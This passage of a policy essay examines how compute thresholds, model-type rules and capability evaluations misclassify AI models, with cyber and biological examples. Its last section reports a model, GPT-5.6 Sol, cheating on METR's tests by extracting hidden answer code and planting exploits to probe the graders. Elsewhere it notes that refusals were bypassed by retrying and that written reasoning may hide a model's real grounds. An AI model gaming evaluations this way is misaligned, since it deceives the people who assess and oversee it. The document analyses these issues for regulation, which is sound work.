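- Adding the teacher's original training as well brings it to 6.1 × 10^25, still below the US state threshold.

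The European Commission's method gives the second total if the outputs are private synthetic data. President Biden's 2023 order did not count synthetic data, according to the joint article. New York's original bill would have covered some distilled models separately, but the legislature removed that clause.

In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes how a company could try to exploit this gap by training a teacher model with more than 10^25 FLOP, never marketing it in the EU, and selling a student model trained with less. Harned points out that this might not work, because Article 51 of the AI Act also allows a model to qualify on its capabilities. But the Commission would first have to notice how capable the student was.

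Counting the teacher's full training compute towards each student would close the gap, but it would also catch weak models. If one teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP produced ten students, all ten would be above the EU threshold, including a tiny model that could only summarise emails. Dividing the teacher's compute equally among them would add only 5 × 10^24 FLOP to each, and the developer could reduce that further by training more students. A developer that buys outputs from another company's model may not know how much compute was used to train it.

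DeepSeek's most capable open-weight model in its V4 series shows how much can depend on these details. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and that DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Another 3% of training compute would take V4-Pro over the EU threshold. After pre-training, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for different subjects, then distilled them into a single model. The specialists' compute counts if the Commission regards them as stages in training V4-Pro, but if it regards them as teachers, the compute for their original training arguably doesn't. The Commission's 30% margin for error also gives a range of about 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the threshold.

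### Synthetic data and reward models

Developers also use models to write training data without trying to copy a particular teacher model. According to Epoch AI, generating this data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, though it considers phi-4 an extreme case. Adding a quarter would raise a model's total from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The compute behind some uses of synthetic data is harder to count. When Moonshot trained Kimi K2, it had models create practice environments with tasks, tools and marking schemes. Developers also use models to discard poor data or break a mathematics problem into steps. This work can take little compute relative to its effect on the finished model, so even a complete count of the compute could understate the benefit.

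Many tasks, such as writing a clear explanation, have no answer that software can check. Developers may then use a reward model to score each attempt during reinforcement learning. The joint article criticized rules in 2025 for ignoring the compute needed to build and run reward models. *Thomson* shows that developers can count at least some of this compute. Using the Commission's hardware-based method, it included the 32 chips that ran judge models throughout each stage of reinforcement learning. But its estimates of how busy the chips were in those stages had margins of 16.5 and 19.3 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for continued pre-training. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of compute, developers may find it harder to say exactly how much they used in total.

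### Inference compute and tools

A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but users can still get better results by letting it reason for longer or try more times. V4-Pro has three modes, all with the same training compute. One answers almost immediately, the second reasons first, and the third reasons first and is also told to check every step and consider each possibility before rejecting it.

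Repeated attempts help most when a user can easily recognise success, as an attacker can when an exploit works. If a model solves a task on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 23% chance of solving the task at least once in five tries and a 90% chance in 45.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the EU threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none attaches a duty to inference compute. He suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons longer or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the reduction will vary between tasks.

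The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far models get in simulated cyberattacks as they use more inference compute. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, includes results from The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A full attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI ran most models ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, and recorded how many steps they completed as they used more tokens.

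More tokens took GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, further into the network, and it kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 before stalling. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Epoch AI accepts that inference compute can often replace additional reinforcement learning on tasks a model can already solve, but says that reinforcement learning also makes some tasks possible that no amount of inference compute would.

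Attackers can afford a lot of inference. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, so the price of one Opus 4.5 solution would cover about 45 V4-Pro runs. The ratio may differ on harder tasks.

Adding inference to the training total would not fix the problem. A model uses about two FLOP per active parameter for each token it processes, so V4-Pro needs roughly 10^19 FLOP to process 100 million tokens, about a millionth of its pre-training compute. An attack that used a thousand such runs would add only 0.1% to the total. Counting all users' inference would give a much larger total, but it would mainly measure the model's popularity.

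Tools can make a model more capable without further training. Anthropic's Claude Code connects a Claude model to software that lets it read files, run programs and correct its mistakes. According to the joint article, OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without them. A regulator that tests the model alone, or knows only its training compute, could miss what the complete product can do.

It is also unclear how to count the training compute of a system made of several models. Harned describes an experiment that combined six open models so that each could build on the others' answers. The combination beat GPT-4o on an automated test of how much people would like its answers, although each model's training compute was below 10^26 FLOP. If each had taken 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 3.6 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, though each model would be below it. But the total would be the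 same for six models that performed no better together than separately.

### Cyber skills below the threshold

AISI's study is also a good test of whether models below a compute threshold can reach skills that worry governments. AISI compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks. These ranged from exercises for people with little security experience to problems that normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

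At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models from four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In AISI's tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI gives no compute estimates, but rough ones can be calculated from the developers' figures. V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* reports that GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If Z.ai built GLM-5.2 on the same base, both V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 were below the EU threshold before later training. Z.ai could then have added about 45% more compute without crossing it.

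Both figures are also less than a tenth of the US state threshold of 10^26 FLOP. To reach it, DeepSeek and Z.ai would each have had to use more than 90% of their model's total compute after pre-training, a larger share than even Cursor's 85%. Both models were therefore probably below the US threshold, but their position relative to the EU threshold is much less certain.

The closed models' compute is unknown. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, a predecessor of Opus 4.6, is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If Opus 4.6 used a similar amount, GLM-5.2 matched it on the short tasks with perhaps a twentieth of the pre-training compute. Some of that advantage would come from general efficiency gains over time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a later DeepSeek base model matched V4-Pro's base model with at most a third as many active parameters.

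Longer attacks were harder for the open models. In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier, but V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models for cyberattacks even when it was new. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but finished none of the challenges in a set of long scenarios. Irregular still put the model's overall cyber ability in the same range as Opus 4.6's, though it was less reliable.

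GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro also hadn't shown that they could match the closed models that caused the most alarm. AISI says that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber capability it had seen, and led to international warnings. Its results for the two open models don't show how soon open models will catch up with those two closed ones. When AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. If so, student models learn a teacher's hardest skills less easily than its general knowledge.

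The study therefore supports only the claim that models probably far below 10^26 FLOP matched the best closed models from four to seven months earlier on many cyber tasks. If a regulator had considered Opus 4.6 dangerous in February 2026 and restricted models by the US state threshold, GLM-5.2 would probably have escaped the restriction in June. A regulator worried only about abilities at the level of Mythos Preview would not have missed either open model in the study.

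The failure matters more with open weights, because the developer can't withdraw them. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but a few more attempts were enough to get past the refusals. AISI's tests may slightly underestimate what the two models can do, because the testers didn't tune their methods to either one. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, so success in them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

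### Expensive models that are weaker than cheaper ones

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is a clear case of the opposite error, in which a compute threshold overrates a model's capability. Epoch AI's rough estimate of its training compute is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold, yet GPT-5 was better and probably took less compute to train.

GLM-5.2, a cheaper open model, has probably overtaken GPT-4.5 too. CAISI judged its overall capabilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, a successor to GPT-5. If GLM-5.2's later training was modest, the EU threshold covers GPT-4.5 but misses the more capable GLM-5.2. GPT-4.5 was among the best models when OpenAI released it in February 2025, so it made sense to cover it then.

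Sometimes a model is relatively weak for its compute from the beginning. Inflection, a US company, reported that its model Inflection-2 took 10^25 FLOP to train. It said that the successor, Inflection-2.5, used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Yet Inflection-2.5 did better than Inflection-2 on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI still lists Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 FLOP because it assumes that the better model took at least as much compute, an assumption that can hide the kind of model a threshold misjudges.

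Compute can also go into an ability that has little to do with the danger. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, which generate video, probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. They could cause harm through convincing fake footage, but their compute isn't evidence that they can break into a computer network.

The next table lists the causes of error and whether counting more of the compute, or counting it differently, would help.

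| Cause | Usual error | Could a better count correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Misses capable models | Partly; developers can count the operations, but the total doesn't reflect how much ability each one adds |
| Distillation | Misses capable students | Partly; counting the teacher's training catches them but also covers weak students |
| Synthetic data and reward models | Misses models close to the threshold | Largely, if developers keep good records; the benefit of better data may still exceed its share of compute |
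| Longer reasoning and repeated attempts | Misses models that improve in use | No; the amount depends on each user and is tiny compared with training |
| Tools and harnesses | Misses capable products | No; they can add ability without more training |
| Several models working together | Misses capable systems | Hardly; adding the models' totals would also cover combinations that work badly |
| Inefficient or outdated training | Covers weak models | Not by counting operations; the regulator would have to adjust for efficiency |
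| Training for an unrelated ability | Covers models that lack the dangerous skill | No; a regulator would have to know what the training taught the model |

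## Do rules about architecture or model type work better?

A rule about a system's design works well when the design changes what can go wrong. But lawmakers have more often used design as a proxy for capability, and those rules misclassify systems much as compute thresholds do.

### The EU's list of techniques

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, defined AI partly by method. Software counted as an AI system if it produced outputs such as predictions or decisions and its developers had used a technique listed in Annex I. Minimize Regret's blog post *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021) reproduces the list, which covered machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods, such as expert systems that apply rules written by specialists; and statistical methods, search and optimisation.

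That last group includes a lot of ordinary software. Kayser-Bril wrote in *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope* that the definition would have covered everything from neural networks to an Excel sheet that uses some statistics. Ireland feared that the definition could cover ordinary automated processes, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a collection of comments from three member states.

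A technique list can also cover one system but not another that behaves identically. Suppose two banks score loan applicants with the same formula. The first bank worked out the weights statistically from past loans, while a manager at the second chose them by judgement. The banks turn down the same people, but the 2021 list clearly covers only the first.

The breadth of the list would have done less harm than this suggests, because most of the draft's duties depended on how people used a system. According to a European Parliament summary, high-risk systems would have faced mandatory requirements, while minimal-risk systems would have had no duties beyond existing law. A spreadsheet that forecasts ice-cream sales would have counted as AI, but it would not have brought any new duties. The digital rights group Access Now defended the broad definition because simple software can also have far-reaching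 effects on people.

According to Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*, several EU governments found even a later French version too broad and ambiguous to separate AI from conventional software. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the governments, agreed on a narrower text that kept machine learning and the logic- and knowledge-based methods but dropped the statistical methods.

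The articles of the final Act do not list techniques. The test is whether a system infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs, and the two remaining groups of methods appear only in the preamble. This test depends more on what the software does than on how its developers wrote it. But the preamble also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the law might still treat the two banks differently.

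### Output type as evidence of general ability

The EU's test for general-purpose models, which combines a compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP with certain types of output, is more carefully designed. The European Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other output allows such a wide range of tasks. It added image and video generation from text because these are also flexible, though usually narrower. The Commission considered it impossible to list every ability that makes a model general, so it used compute and output type. It may add benchmarks later.

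The guidelines give eight examples of models that were each trained for one purpose with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. None is a general-purpose model if it can do only that narrow kind of work.

| What the model does | Does it meet the compute and output test? | Why it is not general-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Plays chess or video games | No | Wrong type of output, and narrow ability |
| Models weather or physical systems | No | Wrong type of output, and narrow ability |
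| Transcribes speech | Yes | Narrow ability |
| Turns text into speech | Yes | Narrow ability |
| Increases the resolution of images | Yes | Narrow ability |
| Fills in damaged or missing parts of images | Yes | Narrow ability |
| Generates music with lyrics | Yes | Narrow ability |
| Generates sound effects | Yes | Narrow ability; its speech is incoherent even in a brief conversation |

Output type decides only two of the eight cases. In the other six, the compute and output test gives the wrong answer, and the Commission corrects it by looking at what the model can do. It also corrects the test in the other direction, by counting a model below 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well. The compute and output test is therefore a first guess about ability, and it is useful to small companies because they can apply it without running any evaluations.

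The threshold's level has little to do with models' ability. The Commission's draft set it at 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* by the law firm Freshfields. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models it had used as examples were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. That is a sensible reason to spare those groups the paperwork, but it doesn't show that their models are less general.

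A larger problem is that the Act's systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models, so a model that does one dangerous thing extremely well can fall outside them. Peppin et al. (2025) note that the Act mentions biological risks among the systemic risks of general-purpose models. But a model that can only design proteins would probably fall outside the rules for the same reason as a weather model, however hazardous its designs. The guidelines don't include a biological example, and someone could argue that a protein sequence is a kind of text, but the model's narrow range of tasks would still count against including it.

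### Parameter counts and named architectures

The AI Act's preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, is general-purpose. The Commission turned this into a compute figure, which reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of data. Two of its reference models have a billion parameters each, but one took 10^23 FLOP to train and the other 6.5 × 10^23.

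Mixture-of-experts models make the count even less informative, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. A small part of the network, called a router, sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of parameters, called experts.

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

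6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B has only 60% as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3, but it uses all of them for every token, and Meta used more than 11 times as much compute to train it. A rule for models with more than 500 billion total parameters would cover only V3, while a rule for models with more than 100 billion active parameters would cover only the Llama model. DeepSeek reported that V3 did better on most of the benchmarks it used, so ranking the two models by active parameters would put them in the wrong order. Ranking them by total parameters gives the right order, but a developer can raise the total by adding experts that contribute very little.

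A rule that names an architecture, such as the transformer, wouldn't distinguish a chatbot from a tool for designing proteins. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini use the transformer, and Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes how researchers also use it to model DNA and proteins.

Developers also change their architectures. Harned describes a version of the transformer that avoids matrix multiplication, which normally takes most of the computation. It needed as little as a tenth of the usual memory during training and performed about as well as an ordinary transformer, though its developers tested it only up to about three billion parameters. If a design like this worked at a much larger size, a rule that described the standard transformer would not cover it, even if it had the same abilities.

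### Biological models

Biological models are a better case for a rule about model type. Many learn from DNA, RNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text, and scientists use them to develop drugs and vaccines. Some could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need their own policies.

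President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump later revoked, included a rule for one type of model. It set the reporting threshold for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold of 10^26.

Epoch AI found that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of six. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained its 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of protein data, using about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

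The lower threshold covered only models trained primarily on biological data, so a model could train on a large amount of that data without being covered. Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters, took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its data included protein and gene databases. Epoch AI concluded that the lower threshold probably didn't apply to Galactica because most of its data was not biological. It also calculated that a model trained with 10^25 operations could learn from all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences while they remained a minority of its data.

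Because of this gap, developers could even have avoided the order by using more compute. Suppose the makers of xTrimoPGLM-100B had added slightly more than a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Training compute would have doubled to about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and protein data would have fallen to just under half the total. On a literal reading, the threshold would then have risen from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP, and the order would no longer have covered the model, even though it had learned from all the same proteins.

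#### Compute says little about biological hazard

Even without this gap, 10^23 operations was a weak guide to danger. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, nearly all built for biology. It concludes that compute is not the main limit on these models, and may matter even less for abilities related to misuse. The amount and quality of data seem to matter more. The models for which Epoch AI has compute figures used from 10^17 to about 10^24 FLOP, and the largest training runs for biology are still about a hundredth the size of those for leading language models.

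Developers had also adapted about one in five of the models from an existing one, most often from ESM-2, a family of protein models. Counting only the compute used for the adaptation would leave out the original training, which produced most of the models' ability.

The research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, assessed biological tools without relying on compute. They identified 1,131 tools, chose 57 of the most advanced, and scored each on its maturity, its availability and its abilities relevant to misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives 13 of the 57 a "Red" rating, for high concern, and 15 an "Amber" rating, for tools that need a closer look case by case. The assessors saw no immediate need for action on the other 29.

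A ban on advanced biological models would therefore cover far too many tools. Even among the 57, for every tool rated Red, it would cover more than two that raised no immediate concerns, and these tools are valuable for medicine. A duty to report or carry out a risk assessment is easier to justify, because 28 of the 57 needed at least a second look. These proportions apply only to the leading tools, since the other 1,074 did not receive the same detailed assessment.

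*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the 13 Red tools, or at least eight, are open source. Their developers can't recall them. Zakaria also says that developers can build many biological tools with modest compute and public data, so controls designed for large language models, such as limits on chip exports, may not work. The 57 leading tools come from 24 countries, so a rule in any one country would reach only some of the developers.

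#### Training data and refusals

The data a biological model was trained on is better evidence of hazard than the model's size. The developers of Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter DNA model, left viruses that can infect human cells out of its training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses.

Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion DNA letters. The usual formula for training compute, which fits its architecture only loosely, gives about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, some 20 times the old US threshold for biological models, set by a 2023 executive order. If its developers had trained a second version that included the viruses they left out, the compute would have been almost the same, but the second version would probably have been more dangerous. A rule about hazardous data could distinguish the two versions, whereas the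 order's only test of the data was how much of it was biological.

Leaving out data is not a lasting safeguard if the developer publishes the weights. Epoch AI warns that someone with the missing data can train the model further and recover the ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) makes a similar point about tools and datasets that developers have filtered for safety. The Forum represents large AI companies, whose own general-purpose models could help users recover what was filtered out. Anyone writing a rule about data would therefore need to consider how the developer releases the model and what others can do with it afterwards.

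Unlike a chatbot, a biological model that only completes DNA or protein sequences can't tell what a user intends or refuse a dangerous request, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. Users sometimes get round a chatbot's refusals, but a model that can't refuse at all needs most of its protection to come from outside, through control of access, data and weights, and monitoring of use. This is true however capable the model is, although a mediocre one might not need much protection.

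Few developers have added such protection. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of the leading language models in its database but only 1.4% (about 17) of the other models. It did not assess whether the safeguards work, but the difference is large enough to justify asking developers of biological models for a plan suited to that type of model. RAND now recommends protecting biological tools and datasets as one part of a wider defence, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

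Rules for separate types still miss what the types can do together. Many advanced biological tools are hard to use because users may have to choose the right one, write scripts and interpret technical results. The Frontier Model Forum expects AI agents, which are general-purpose models that can plan and use other software, to take over more of this work. Evaluators who test only the agent could miss what it can do with a biological tool, while those who test only the tool could assume that it requires an expert user. The Forum therefore recommends testing them together. Zakaria also warns that rigid categories miss risks at the boundaries between types.

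### Systems that keep learning

Some design features create a problem for regulators regardless of how capable the system is. For example, most AI systems stop learning before release, but a developer can let one keep learning as people use it. The test results a regulator saw then describe an earlier version of the system.

Suppose software for reading scans detects 95% of tumours in its trials, then learns for six months in a hospital with mostly elderly patients. It might now detect 97% of tumours in elderly patients but only 85% in younger ones. The 95% figure was accurate at approval but would no longer be reliable.

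In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguished "locked" algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. The AI devices the FDA had allowed onto the market by then were typically locked. Adaptive algorithms, which change with use, raised the question of when a change is large enough to need a new review.

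In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some changes to medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and how they could affect safety. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without another application, but significant changes outside the plan still need a new review. The rule limits how far a device can move from the version the FDA assessed, without banning learning.

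The EU's AI Act treats high-risk systems that continue to learn in a similar way. Providers don't need a new assessment for changes that they planned and had assessed at the start. The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system learns from results it has influenced. For example, a system that reads scans might wrongly report a tumour, a tired doctor might accept the report, and the system might then be trained on the doctor's agreement as if it confirmed the tumour.

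European aviation has been more cautious. The EU Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that are fully trained before approval and frozen afterward, and leaves learning in operation for later. This suits aviation authorities, which approve a design and expect every aircraft of that type to match it. If 100 aircraft each learned from their own flights, the authority would soon have 100 slightly different designs to check.

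A system with a "locked" model can still change. The company may replace the frozen model with a new version every week, or connect it to a memory that changes how it responds. Regulators should therefore ask whether the system's behaviour can change significantly without a new test. It is less important whether the change comes from learning, an update or stored information.

### Comparing systems with equal ability

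To judge a rule about architecture or model type, a regulator can compare two systems that perform equally well on every relevant test and differ only in the feature the rule targets. The rule is sound if that feature changes what could go wrong or which safeguards would work. Otherwise, the feature was only a proxy for capability.

If two AI systems that read scans have the same score but only one keeps learning, that system's score is likely to go out of date. A rule about continued learning therefore addresses a difference that the scores don't show. A rule about parameter counts doesn't do this, because a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model with the same abilities are equally dangerous if people can use them in the same ways. The EU's criterion based on output types doesn't measure danger either, but it is still an easy way to find models that may be general-purpose.

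The 2023 order's rule for biological models is partly justified. These models can't refuse harmful requests, which is a good reason for separate safeguards even if a chatbot contains just as much biological knowledge. But the threshold of 10^23 training operations was only a guess at what a model could do. A better rule would keep the category but replace the threshold with questions about hazardous training data, what the model can do and who can access it.

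In 2025, researchers from several AI companies and research institutes suggested that developers consider whether people can read a model's reasoning when deciding how to train and deploy it. Many models write out their steps in ordinary language before they answer, so a person or another program can check them for signs of cheating or harmful plans. A model that does the same reasoning in internal numbers may score just as well on tests but be harder to supervise. But written reasoning can leave out what led to an answer, so a developer that relies on it as a safeguard should have to show that monitors can catch bad behaviour by reading it.

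## Can capability be measured well enough to decide a release?

A law that restricts models above a capability threshold depends on measuring what each model can do, as does comparing two equally capable systems. Results from 2026 show that the same model can fall on either side of a threshold, depending on how testers run and score the test.

### From a harm to a pass mark

Testers begin by naming a harm, such as a criminal using a model to take over a small company's network. They can't let the model attack a real company, so they choose tasks that stand in for the attack. For example, the UK's AISI uses The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated network.

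The testers next try to get the best performance the model can give, a step called elicitation. They connect it to suitable tools, write clear instructions, allow it plenty of tokens and try to stop it refusing. They then compare the result with a baseline, such as the time human experts need or what people achieve without the model. Finally, someone sets a pass mark, for example completing the whole attack at least once in ten attempts.

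A model that passes a test for a dangerous ability has shown that it has that ability. Failing is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the testers may have given it poor tools or too few attempts. A model that completes an attack on 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row.

### Choosing the tasks

An attacker has to find a flaw in a system and then exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses Anthropic's Mythos Preview on each skill separately and reaches different conclusions for the two. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

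Epoch knew of no public benchmark for finding software flaws that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at the flaws that organisations reported. The 21 organisations reported 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its partners access to the model, and 262% more than the baseline in May. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so the partners may have found more simply because they searched more. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily checked software, and raised four false alarms. A law about "cyber capability" would need to name the skill it means, because a single score could hide a difference like this.

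A model can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the harm being tested. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack, which involves industrial control systems. Mythos Preview did not finish it because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Success in these simulations can also overstate a model's ability, since the model is not penalized for setting off alarms that would alert a real company.

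Some tests have become too easy. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, only six of the short, self-contained tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't estimate how long a task would have to be for them to fail. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time, and accepts that the results understate what the models can do.

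A ceiling like this is a problem only for a threshold above it. Full marks on the eight-hour tasks are enough to apply a law that restricts models that can complete an eight-hour attack, but they don't show whether a model can complete an attack that would take an expert a month.

### How much the harness matters

The clearest recent evidence on harnesses comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for OpenAI's leading model on the day of its release in September 2026: 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test anything dangerous, but the same problem would arise in a test that did.

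The first harness works the same way for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The second uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The two scores also come from different reasoning settings, but this hardly affects the comparison. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the first harness and 98.6% with the second. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2% with the first and 96.7% with the second.

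If the games had tested a dangerous ability and the legal threshold had been 80%, the choice of harness would have decided whether the law covered Astra. OpenAI had already noticed this effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but Sol solved all six levels after OpenAI enabled the two settings.

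OpenAI wanted a high score, so it had a reason to find out why the first results were low. A developer that needed a low score to release its product could leave the settings alone, so such a developer should not have the final say over the harness.

A shared harness is best for comparing models, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. But a regulator who wants to know what criminals could do with a model should test it with the strongest harness they could plausibly obtain. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW was among the outlets that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

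### Testing the right version

Safeguards can also lower a score. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, describes a test in which the research firm SemiAnalysis gave models long work tasks in 11 fields. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, and GPT-6 Astra came third with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis thinks that safety filters lowered both models' scores. Without the three fields in which the filters intervened, including cybersecurity and biology, Astra comes first.

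Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest in biology, which SemiAnalysis attributes to looser filters. If so, its lead reflects fewer refusals rather than greater knowledge. Scores measured with filters on are useful for judging what an ordinary user can get from a product, but they are a poor guide for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because other people can remove the safeguards.

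Developers also keep changing a model while others test it. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. A newer checkpoint, a copy saved later in development, completed it in six of ten.

That difference is weak evidence on its own. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would still occur about a quarter of the time. Other results make a real improvement more likely. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, and Epoch found it much stronger across its set of benchmarks.

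According to The Decoder, Anthropic's partners received the stronger checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that some early comparisons had used the weaker one, which was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also found that this led some people to think Mythos Preview was nothing special. A regulator who relied on those comparisons would have judged a model the partners weren't using. A release rule therefore has to require tests of the version people will get, and further tests after a significant update.

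### Marking a model that cheats

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on programming tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, known as the model's 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

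METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests METR would use to mark its work.

The next table shows how the treatment of cheating changes the result. The 40-hour limit in the last column is invented.

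| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above a 40-hour limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably | Yes |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

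The best way to score cheating on a test depends on which harm the regulator is worried about. A stolen answer is no evidence that a model can do a week of programming. But if the concern is hacking, a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some of the relevant skill. The wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats, so a law would have to specify the wording as well as the scoring.

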